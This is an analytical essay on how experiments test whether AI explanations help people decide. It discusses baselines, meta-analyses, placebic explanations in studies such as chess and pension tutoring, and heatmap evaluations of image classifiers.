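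The 24 points should be treated with caution, partly because each condition had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, so at least one of them is probably an error. The baseline looks weak too. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, whose pilot participants averaged 67% on LSAT questions with no AI. That pilot used a different selection of questions and different people, but the prediction-only group scored just 48.5%, so the advice alone may have lowered scores. Cohen and colleagues had no unaided group on this task to rule that out.

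### Pooled results

Single experiments like these are too small to settle whether explanations have a slight benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 papers, all on classification tasks. It measures effects as standardized mean differences, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a standardized difference of 0.5 would be about 5 or 6 points and a difference of 0.1 about 1 point.

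AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76) and by 0.09 compared with AI without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from flaws such as unclear assignment to groups, exclusion of participants after the fact and selective reporting. Compared with AI without explanations, the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The effect in low-risk studies was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

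An experimenter would need about 1,900 people per group to detect a standardized effect of 0.09 with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 per condition, and Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 on each task, so their non-significant results do not contradict Haag's small positive average.

It is tempting to subtract 0.09 from 0.52 and conclude that the AI's predictions contribute 0.43 and the explanations the rest. The subtraction would be valid within one experiment that had all three conditions. Haag's two averages come from different sets of studies, with about 4,600 participants in one and 7,700 in the other, and the sets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. An invented example shows what can go wrong:

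| | Unaided | Prediction-only | With explanation | Spread of scores | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 60% | not run | 70% | 20 points | 0.5 against unaided |
| Experiment B | not run | 70% | 72% | 20 points | 0.1 against prediction-only |

Subtracting gives 0.4 for the effect of the prediction. But if a prediction-only group in experiment A would also have scored 70%, the true effect of the prediction there was 0.5 and the explanation added nothing. In experiment B, nobody knows what the prediction contributed. The spread of scores may also differ between studies, and then the same gain in percentage points produces a different standardized difference.

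Haag's second baseline varies across studies. In some, the comparison group saw only the prediction, while in others, including Bansal and colleagues', it also saw a confidence score. The average of 0.09 therefore combines an easier test for explanations with a harder one.

When the baseline was AI without explanations, the effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation (p = 0.49). It was 0.11 for explanations that score features, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. When the baseline was no support, the types did differ significantly (p < 0.001), but Haag gives that result little weight because it may reflect differences between the AI systems used with each type.

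Of the 235 reports that passed Haag's screening for topic, user experiments and a measure of performance, 82 (more than a third) could not contribute to either average. Haag excluded them because they had neither a control group without support nor one with unexplained AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) also used AI alone as a baseline. It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, with and without explanations. People with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

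Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This would help explain the bird result, and it supports Bansal and colleagues' decision to control the AI's accuracy relative to people's before testing explanations.

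The 2024 analysis found that explanations from the AI did not significantly affect the results, and it advised researchers to put less emphasis on them. This evidence is less direct than Haag's because it compares experiments that had explanations with experiments that did not, so differences in the tasks or participants could hide a benefit or create the appearance of one.

The same caution applies to a more favourable result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and pool experiments on generative AI, reaching 1,955 effects from 420 papers by October 2026. The overall pattern was similar, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people or AI. This time, gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct it for the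 number of features tested. Because the baseline is people alone, the larger gains could also arise if the systems that gave explanations made better predictions. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a score for the AI alone, so for most of this newer literature it is unknown whether people with AI did better or worse than the AI alone.

### Learning, contesting and checking

One reply to these results is that people may need to see many cases, with the correct answers, before they learn which explanations accompany mistakes, and most experiments don't give them that chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of them. When people had both explanations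 and this feedback, they beat the better of human or AI alone by 0.30, although the interval from −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. When they had explanations without feedback, they fell short by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11).

The comparison is between studies, and none of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally. The favourable estimate rests on 24 effects from a handful of papers, including Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues had matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which by itself makes complementary performance easier to reach. Berger and colleagues added such characteristics to their models one at a time, and the direction of the result held. The baseline is still a problem, because people given feedback and explanations in the Bansal and Alufaisan experiments did not do significantly better than people given feedback and the AI's answer without an explanation.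 The reanalysis makes a good case for giving people feedback. To show that explanations help people learn from feedback, one experiment would have to vary both and track accuracy over successive cases.

Learning can also mean getting better at doing the task without the AI. Haag's average does not cover this, because it excludes studies that showed explanations only after a task to help with the next one. To test for this kind of learning, researchers would take the AI away and compare people who had practised with explanations to those who had practised with predictions alone.

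Explanations also serve purposes that have little to do with the user's accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want an explanation so that they can contest the refusal, perhaps because the bank had the wrong figure for their income. A law may require reasons whether or not they improve decisions. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model. Bansal and colleagues cite a case in which doctors examining an interpretable model of pneumonia risk noticed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death. Finding that fault could prevent harm to many patients, but an experiment that scored doctors on individual cases would not measure this benefit. Bansal and colleagues also report that, among participants who described using the highlights, about 3 in 10 on each set of reviews said the highlights helped them read faster.

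These purposes call for different outcome measures, but they still need a baseline. For contesting decisions, an evaluator could compare how many wrongful refusals people overturn when given reasons and when given only the decision. For auditing a model, the evaluator could compare how many faults reviewers find with and without its explanations.

The existing experiments are most informative about whether explanations help people check individual decisions, because accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong measures this directly. The evidence is mostly unfavourable to explanations, with the LSAT result of Cohen and colleagues as the main exception. A hospital or court that adds explanations to help staff catch the AI's errors would need to test the explanations on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, comparing staff who see them with staff who see the same wrong answers without explanations.

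## Explanations that say nothing as the control

Even a clear gain over the prediction alone may come from the mere presence of an explanation, so some researchers add a placebic explanation, one that gives no information. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter with 5 or 20 pages to copy approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, that the experimenter was in a hurry.

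Having to make copies is no reason to go first, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues called an empty reason like this "placebic" information. If people attend to content, the empty reason should get no more agreement than giving no reason, but if they respond to the form of the request, it should work as well as a real reason. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more.

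| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| Both | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond out of habit until a request takes some effort, and then start to consider the reason.

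The experiment is famous, but it has little data. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when given an empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 given no reason, and an exact test of that difference gives p = 0.08. The published test was significant because it compared the bare request with both kinds of reason combined. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that over favours of both sizes the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. He also shows that popular accounts leave out the large favours and present "because" as a word that works on anyone.

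Replications have had mixed results. Heino, Knittle and colleagues knew of only one published direct replication when they wrote *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (2018). It found standardized differences of 0.67 for an empty reason and 0.69 for a real one, after excluding 34 of its 163 participants. Looser replications found effects between 0.15 and 0.43. In their own trial, Heino and colleagues sent 280 students text reminders to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason that began with "because" made no detectable difference, and the trial could rule out effects larger than about 0.3. Those reasons had some content, so the result counts against the power of giving reasons in general.

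In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Folkes found signs that people at copiers do listen. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel sick. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a weaker claim than the one usually attributed to them.

### Empty explanations in software

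*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the experiment to an app that recommends meals, a low-risk use chosen to match the small favour. Participants used a mock-up with fixed recommendations to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. When the app asked for personal details, for example, the empty version read "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real version described how the algorithm used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs.

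Afterwards, 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 who had empty explanations and all 10 who had real ones. On the other four trust statements, the median answer was 4 out of 5 for both kinds of explanation. Without explanations, it was 3 on three of the statements and 4 on the other. The gap between 2 and 9 is unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups of ten. But groups this small cannot show that empty and real explanations produce equal trust, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. All the participants had a background in IT.

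The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. A promise in the supposedly empty text may have produced this difference, rather than a placebo effect on behaviour. The placebic group read that they would reach "the best result" with the recommendation because the algorithm had calculated it. People without explanations saw the recommendation but not this promise. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

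Eiband and colleagues suggested that future experimenters use a placebic explanation as a baseline, "not (only)" a condition with no explanation. Mohseni and colleagues describe this as a proposal to replace the no-explanation condition, but the bracketed "only" means that experimenters could use both.

*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert, 2022) compared real explanations with empty ones and with no explanation, using 37 teenagers on a website that recommended maths exercises. The empty explanation attributed the recommendation to the site's algorithm. The real one referred to the student's level and included a chart of how many attempts similar students had needed. Real explanations produced a higher combined trust score than either empty explanations (p = 0.013) or no explanation (p = 0.014), and the two baselines did not differ significantly. In the meal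 app, by contrast, the empty explanation had an effect on trust similar to that of a real one.

Measured by clicks, however, students who saw no explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those who saw an empty one (p = 0.039). If this result holds in a larger sample, an evaluator who counted clicks and compared a real explanation only with no explanation would credit the real one with some acceptance that an empty sentence could also have produced.

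### Chess puzzles with three kinds of advice

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) set out to show that "no explanation" is too easy a baseline. They expected almost any explanation, good or bad, to leave users more satisfied than none. Their experiment taught online workers two chess tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

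Participants first practised on up to ten puzzles. After a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a placebic explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing because participants already knew the agent recommended the best move. The last group saw what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Participants then attempted five puzzles without help, to test what they had learned. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests types of text rather than a method for generating them.

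The score for each puzzle rewarded both accuracy and speed:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Each puzzle needed two correct moves, so someone who solved a puzzle without mistakes in about 41 seconds would score 1/√(2 × 41) = 0.110. The last row of the table gives the equivalent times for the other test scores.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the test data | 20 | 25 | 25 |
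| Mean practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Mean test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Equivalent time for a test puzzle without mistakes | 41 seconds | 48 seconds | 30 seconds |

On the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (p = 0.024) but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. With only the placebic baseline, the paper could have reported that good explanations help people learn chess tactics. With only the no-explanation baseline, it would have had no significant benefit to report. The arithmetic shows why the placebo was the easier baseline to beat:

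(actionable − none) = (actionable − placebic) + (placebic − none)

0.019 = 0.027 − 0.008

About 30% of the advantage over the placebo exists because the placebo group scored lower than the group given no explanation. That shortfall was not statistically significant, so the data do not show that empty explanations harm learning, or even that the two baselines differ. The comparisons with the two baselines fell on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, but with 20 to 25 people per group, a modest change in the scores could have moved either across it.

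During practice, the placebic group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.024), although it received no additional information. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty messages gave people confidence in the agent and in themselves. The advantage disappeared once the agent was removed.

Among the 96 people who completed the final survey, satisfaction with the practice section (p = 0.50) and with the agent (p = 0.85) did not differ significantly between groups. This does not support the premise that any explanation pleases people more than none. Shymanski and colleagues also take this result to support another of their hypotheses, that empty and actionable explanations satisfy people equally. But with about 30 people per group, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that satisfaction was equal.

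Shymanski and colleagues also point out a flaw in the interface, which briefly blurred the rest of the screen whenever an explanation appeared. People without explanations could move on without interruption, and time affected the score. The researchers suspect that annoyance at the messages explains why neither kind of explanation raised satisfaction and why actionable explanations did not lead to significantly better test results than no explanations.

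The blur could well have affected satisfaction. It is a less convincing reason for the test result, because no explanations appeared during the test and any effect would have had to carry over from practice. During practice, when the blur should have directly taken time from the explanation groups, both still scored higher than the group without explanations. The comparison between actionable and placebic explanations does not have this problem, because the screen blurred for both groups.

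The way the researchers filtered the data is another reason for caution. They discarded test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 9 of the 29 people without explanations, 6 of the 31 with placebic ones and 12 of the 37 with actionable ones. Because the filter depended on how people performed after the teaching, the remaining groups may have differed in ability even though the original groups were alike.

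### When to claim a pension

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a task that few participants knew. Americans can start claiming a Social Security pension at any age from 62 to 70, and waiting increases the monthly payment. The 189 participants, in three groups of 63, tried to choose the best claiming ages for imaginary individuals and couples. After each of ten practice cases, all of them saw the correct ages and their own errors, and two of the groups also saw explanations.

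For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic text stated only that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable text explained that the person would gain from higher monthly payments because they had a long lifespan. The test had ten more cases and 18 ages to choose from, and nobody received explanations during it.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
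| Mean error per choice in practice | 3.23 years | 3.36 years | 2.95 years |
| Mean error per choice in the test | 2.87 years | 3.05 years | 2.52 years |

As with the chess result, the actionable group did significantly better on test error than the placebic group (p = 0.0025) but not significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.073). Participants also earned a bonus for each choice, which fell by a quarter for every year of error and reached zero at four years. On this measure the actionable group did significantly better than both the placebic group (p = 0.0075) and the group without explanations (p = 0.036). The two measures can give different results because an error of eight years reduced the bonus no more than an error of four. The abstract's statement that the actionable group significantly outperformed the others on objective measures therefore holds in full only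 for the bonus.

The evidence that actionable explanations reduced error is also stronger than "not significant" suggests. The published means and test statistic imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.88 years, so the actionable group's advantage was about 0.6 standard deviations over the placebo group and 0.4 over the group given no explanation. The p-value of 0.073 includes a correction for comparing three groups. Without that correction it would be about 0.03, so an experiment with the same means and spread but no placebo group would probably have reported a significant benefit.

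The follow-up strengthens the case that a good explanation teaches people more than no explanation, at least when they know little about the task and the explanation gives a rule they can reuse. The placebo was again the easier baseline to beat, and the placebic group again had the worst test results, though not significantly worse than the group without explanations.

Shymanski and colleagues go further and report that those two groups performed equivalently. In their equivalence test, they treated any difference in error under half a year as negligible. This margin is generous, since the actionable group and the group without explanations differed by only 0.35 years.

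Again, people given placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice section than people given none (p = 0.61). This may be partly because of the questions, which people answered after the test and which asked, for example, whether the practice had prepared them well for it. People who made larger errors gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.39), so the ratings probably reflect how well people thought they had done. Neither experiment supports the argument that researchers need a placebo because any explanation makes users happier than none.

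### What a placebo controls for

A better argument for placebos is that they help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any explanation at all. An explanation takes time to read and draws attention to the recommendation. It may also slow people down or make the system look open about its reasoning. A placebic explanation can have the same effects without the content. Marusich and colleagues found that neutral explanations made people follow an AI more often than the prediction alone did, without making them more accurate. They had no placebo control, so it is unclear whether the reasons in the text convinced people or any paragraph of similar length would have had the same effect.

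Giving a reason at the photocopier was also a courtesy between people, so software may benefit less from giving one. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when they seemed to come from a person, not a machine.

Placebos in medicine also control for patients' expectations. In AI experiments, people can believe that a clever system is helping them without seeing any explanation. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) told people that a system was adapting a task to them but kept the difficulty constant. A prediction-only group already shares this belief, so a study with such a group does not need a placebic explanation to control for it.

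Empty explanations also differ from medical placebos in that readers can see they are empty, whereas a patient cannot tell an inert pill from a real one by looking at it. Ooge and colleagues report that most of the teenagers on the maths site noticed the explanations were empty, although one decided to trust the algorithm because the site said the algorithm had made the recommendation. The placebic group also had the lowest median ratings for the site's competence and integrity, though not significantly lower than the group without explanations. If an empty explanation irritates people or makes a system look evasive, a real one can outperform it without being any better than no explanation.

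Whether a sentence is empty also depends on what the reader knows. "This move is the most advantageous" tells something new to a person who thinks the agent suggests moves that are only decent. Some of the placebic texts about pensions listed the factors that determine the best claiming age. Those factors were already on the screen, but repeating them can still draw a beginner's attention to them. An experimenter could check whether a text taught people anything by asking what they know about the system before and after they read it.

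The placebo must also resemble the real explanation in length and appearance to control for reading time and visual appeal. On the maths site, the real explanation had a chart and the placebo was a single sentence, so the chart's appearance may have caused some of the extra trust.

False or irrelevant explanations are a different kind of control. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people answering questions about videos agreed with the AI least often if they saw poor explanations, even less often than people who saw none, although the AI was equally accurate for everyone. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, an AI predicted whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed it when it gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how it worked than when it gave none. A real explanation may therefore beat such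 a control only because it does less harm. Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading and false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. Their objection would also apply if an experimenter presented a heatmap that ignores the model, or a random component of a network, as a neutral placebo.

*Quality Without Usefulness* used explanations written for other cases as its placebo, which carries the same risk. Two language models, standing in for people, judged how large a forecasting error was. They were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and none of these differences was significant. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The paper attributes the increase to the presence of text, although the increase for the placebo just missed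 significance (p = 0.051). The placebo helps to explain the change in confidence, which a no-explanation baseline alone would only have detected.

To decide whether a product should include an explanation, experimenters need to compare it with no explanation, since that is the practical alternative. They need a placebo, an explanation with no content, to show that people used what the real explanation said. Including both controls requires 50% more participants than including one, and correcting for all the possible comparisons makes it harder for each to reach statistical significance. Experimenters can reduce this correction by naming in advance the one or two comparisons their claim depends on. If they can run only two groups and want to know whether to show an explanation, the second group should see none.

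## One image task with six comparison conditions

A heatmap unrelated to the model can serve as a control for real ones. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included one when they compared explanations of a single image classifier with several baselines. Their 320 lay participants judged whether the classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Of these, 161 judged photographs from ImageNet, which span 1,000 categories, and 159 judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

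The classifier, a neural network called ResNet-34, gave each picture a label and a confidence score. In one example it labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, another colourful bird, and the participant should have rejected the label. The experiment had six conditions:

- AI alone had no participants. A rule accepted the label if the confidence score reached a threshold (0.55 for ImageNet, 0.50 for dogs) and rejected it otherwise.
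- Confidence only showed people the picture, the label and the confidence score.
- GradCAM added a heatmap computed from the activations and gradients in the classifier's last convolutional layer.
- Extremal Perturbation added a heatmap made by searching for the small set of pixels that gives the classifier the most confidence in its label.
- The salient-object condition added a heatmap from a different network, which finds the main object in a picture and ignores the classifier.
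- Nearest images added the three training pictures with the predicted label that the classifier represents as most similar to the picture.

AI alone is harder to beat here than the classifier's raw accuracy. Accepting every ImageNet label would be right about 73% of the time. Rejecting labels below the confidence threshold raises this to 80.79%, because those labels are mostly wrong.

The confidence-only condition is the prediction-only baseline, and it is also a demanding one. Before each question, all participants read a short definition of the label and saw three random training pictures of that category. The nearest-images group therefore had to do better than people who had already seen examples. The study had no unaided-human condition because nobody can judge a label without seeing it.

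### Results on the controlled sets

For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues chose 150 pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, 150 that it labelled wrongly and 150 adversarial ones, which they had altered slightly to make it fail. This is not a natural mix of pictures. Each participant judged 30 pictures, and the table gives the average accuracy per participant.

| Condition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
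|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Nearest images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest images did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the salient-object heatmap. They also scored 3.6 points higher than people shown confidence only, but that lead is borderline, at about twice its standard error, and the paper does not report it as significant. On dogs, however, people shown the nearest images or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown confidence only.

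The classifier was wrong on two thirds of these pictures, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any of the groups judging dogs. An explanation that makes people more trusting loses points on such a set. The results for the natural pictures, without the adversarial ones, separate trust from judgement:

| Outcome | Confidence only | GradCAM | Extremal Perturbation | Salient-object heatmap | Nearest images |
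|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: right labels accepted | 85.62% | 89.14% | 86.67% | 83.77% | 89.28% |
| ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | 60.80% | 59.38% | 60.31% | 60.42% | 63.33% |
| Dogs: right labels accepted | 75.14% | 77.85% | 79.03% | 71.17% | 79.56% |
| Dogs: wrong labels rejected | 41.71% | 39.47% | 32.48% | 46.18% | 33.01% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest images were better than the confidence-only group at accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones. On dogs, they accepted right labels 4 percentage points more often but rejected wrong ones 9 points less often. The nearest images of the wrong breed often look almost identical to the dog being labeled, and lay people who see the resemblance take it as confirmation that the label is right.

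Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) found the same pattern with wild bees in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*. They recruited 1,200 people to tell apart three species that are easy to confuse. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its label agreed with it 47% of the time, and people who also saw its confidence agreed 52% of the time. Agreement was 63% and 69% in the two groups that also saw similar training pictures. Accuracy over all the pictures was no better with any explanation than with the label alone.

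### Results for a natural mix of pictures

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate the teams would be on the original datasets, where the classifier is usually right. They had sorted the natural pictures into easy, medium and hard, and they weighted people's accuracy on each kind by how common it is. A picture was easy if the classifier was right with high confidence (at least 0.8) or wrong with low confidence (below 0.3), and hard if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. For medium pictures, the classifier's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6.

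On ImageNet, AI alone scored 80.79%, people shown confidence only scored 84.79%, and people shown the best heatmap, GradCAM, scored 88.77%. Showing people the nearest images also raised scores by about 4 points over confidence only. On dogs, AI alone scored 81.14%, higher than people shown confidence only (about 76%) and the heatmap groups, but lower than people shown the nearest images (82.88%).

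Weighting the same answers by the natural mix thus moved the nearest images from one of the worst conditions on dogs to the best. In that mix, 71% of the weight is on dogs that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence. People shown the nearest images accepted 97% of those labels, compared with 87% for people shown only the classifier's confidence. This difference adds nearly 8 points to their score, which is more than their whole lead. A designer whose classifier is right about as often as this one could reasonably prefer the nearest images for dogs, unless the goal is to have people catch errors.

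The comparison with AI alone unfairly favours the teams. The 80.79% for AI alone covers all the pictures, but the team estimates leave out those with confidence from 0.3 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.8, where the threshold rule does poorly. Nguyen and colleagues considered the omitted pictures too few to matter, but they make up a fifth of the ImageNet pictures.

The paper's appendix contains enough to calculate how the rule does on the remaining pictures. It is right on every easy picture and wrong on every hard one by definition. From the way its accuracy changes as the threshold moves from 0.40 to 0.60, it must be right on about 56% of the medium ones. Easy pictures are 75.2% of the total, medium ones 17.3% and hard ones 7.5%, so

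AI alone on the same ImageNet pictures = 75.2% × 1 + 17.3% × 0.56 + 7.5% × 0 ≈ 85%

People shown only confidence scores therefore did no better than the rule, and GradCAM's advantage shrinks from 8 points to about 4. The same calculation for dogs also gives about 85%, so even people shown the nearest images were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

The paper assumes that AI alone scores 0% on the adversarial pictures, because the classifier mislabelled all of them. That is the score for accepting every label, whereas the threshold rule would have correctly rejected the labels of at least the third of the pictures that had low confidence. People still did much better than that on the adversarial ImageNet pictures, scoring 75.07% when shown the nearest images. On the adversarial dog pictures, people did best when shown only the classifier's confidence.

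### The conclusion from each baseline

GradCAM could be a success or a failure in this experiment, depending on the comparison. The differences below come from the controlled sets.

| GradCAM compared with | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +0.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Salient-object heatmap | +0.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Nearest images | −3.5 points (significant) | +3.4 points |

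Comparing people with heatmaps to AI alone on the natural mix would lead us to conclude that they improve on the AI for ImageNet, but that the AI does better without people for dogs. Neither result shows what the heatmap contributed, because people who see only the AI's confidence also form a team with it.

Compared with showing only confidence, GradCAM made no difference on the controlled sets but added 4 points on the natural ImageNet mix. Most of that gain came from people accepting more correct labels, which matters more when the classifier is usually right.

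The comparison with the salient-object heatmap shows no sign that people benefited from information about this particular classifier. On the natural ImageNet mix, the heatmap groups, including the one whose heatmap ignored the classifier, beat the published AI-alone score by about 6 to 8 points. Without this control, researchers might have concluded that users had understood the classifier better, even though a map of the main object would have given them most of the same help.

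GradCAM was a poorer choice than the nearest images for ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this comparison with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used GradCAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who used the nearest images averaged 76.67%. No expert worked with confidence only, so we don't know whether the nearest images helped the experts or GradCAM hindered them.

### Overlap with human-drawn boxes

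Developers often choose between heatmap methods by measuring how well the heatmaps match boxes that people have drawn around the object, without testing the methods on users. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether these scores predicted how accurate people were on each image. They used three measures: overlap, the pointing game, and whether the overlap between the box around the heatmap and the human-drawn box reached 0.5.

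The highest correlation was 0.22, between overlap and accuracy for GradCAM on ImageNet, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The pointing game's correlation with accuracy was 0.21 in the same setting. For GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged a label correctly even when the heatmap missed most of the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

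The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people judged each picture in each condition. This makes the accuracy for a single picture very rough, and random error weakens correlations. The test also covered only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it does not show whether overlap predicts how well people catch mistakes. Still, a developer who picked a heatmap method by its overlap with the boxes would have little reason to expect better decisions from users. A separate objection is that a human-drawn box may not show what the classifier used.

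### Predicting the model instead of judging the picture

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also used a heatmap that does not depend on the model, but gave participants a different task, which was to learn to predict the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The explanations appeared only while participants were studying, so nobody could read the answer off a heatmap during the test.

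Each of three datasets had about 240 participants, split into eight groups. Six groups saw heatmaps from different methods, one saw no explanation, and one saw a bottom-up saliency map, which marks whatever stands out in the picture. Colin and colleagues included the saliency map to check whether any heatmap would help simply by making people more engaged. Their utility score divides accuracy with an explanation by the accuracy of the group without one, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

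| Dataset | No explanation | Map that ignores the model | Best real heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased model | 1 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 1 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Two species of fox | 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Real heatmaps clearly helped with the first dataset, where the model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. With GradCAM, people predicted the model's answers correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% without an explanation and 59% with the map that doesn't depend on the model. Three methods also helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, which the model often confused.

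The control map did no better than no explanation, so greater engagement does not account for the successes. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim. The evidence for this is weak. The control scored slightly above the baseline for leaves. It scored 3 percentage points below the baseline for huskies and wolves, but with about 30 people per group and 21 test pictures each, chance alone would produce a gap of about that size.

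The two experiments used the same type of control and got different results because their participants needed different information. To decide whether a picture shows a lorikeet, people need to look at the bird and know what lorikeets look like. A map of the main object can help them look at the bird regardless of what the classifier did. When this map works as well as GradCAM, the task probably does not require information about the classifier.

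To predict a biased model's answers, people have to find out that it uses the snow. A map made from the picture alone contains no information about the model, so a real heatmap that beats it has probably conveyed some. But the control map may mislead people in this task, because it can draw their attention to the animal instead of the snow. Colin and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing both kinds of map with a condition in which people saw no explanation.

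Their explanation for the failure with foxes may also apply to the dog breeds. A heatmap shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not which features of that part mattered. If the ears of two species differ only in shape, highlighting the ears does not show which shape indicates which species. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful the more alike the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. A common automatic test of faithfulness, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score falls, did not predict which methods helped people.

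### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found that the maps' usefulness depended heavily on the task. They were most useful when people had to work out what the AI was doing, especially to detect a bias. They rarely helped people classify images, but they did help as feedback for people learning a new category. The journal version (2025) also reports that saliency maps often had no effect on human performance or made it worse.

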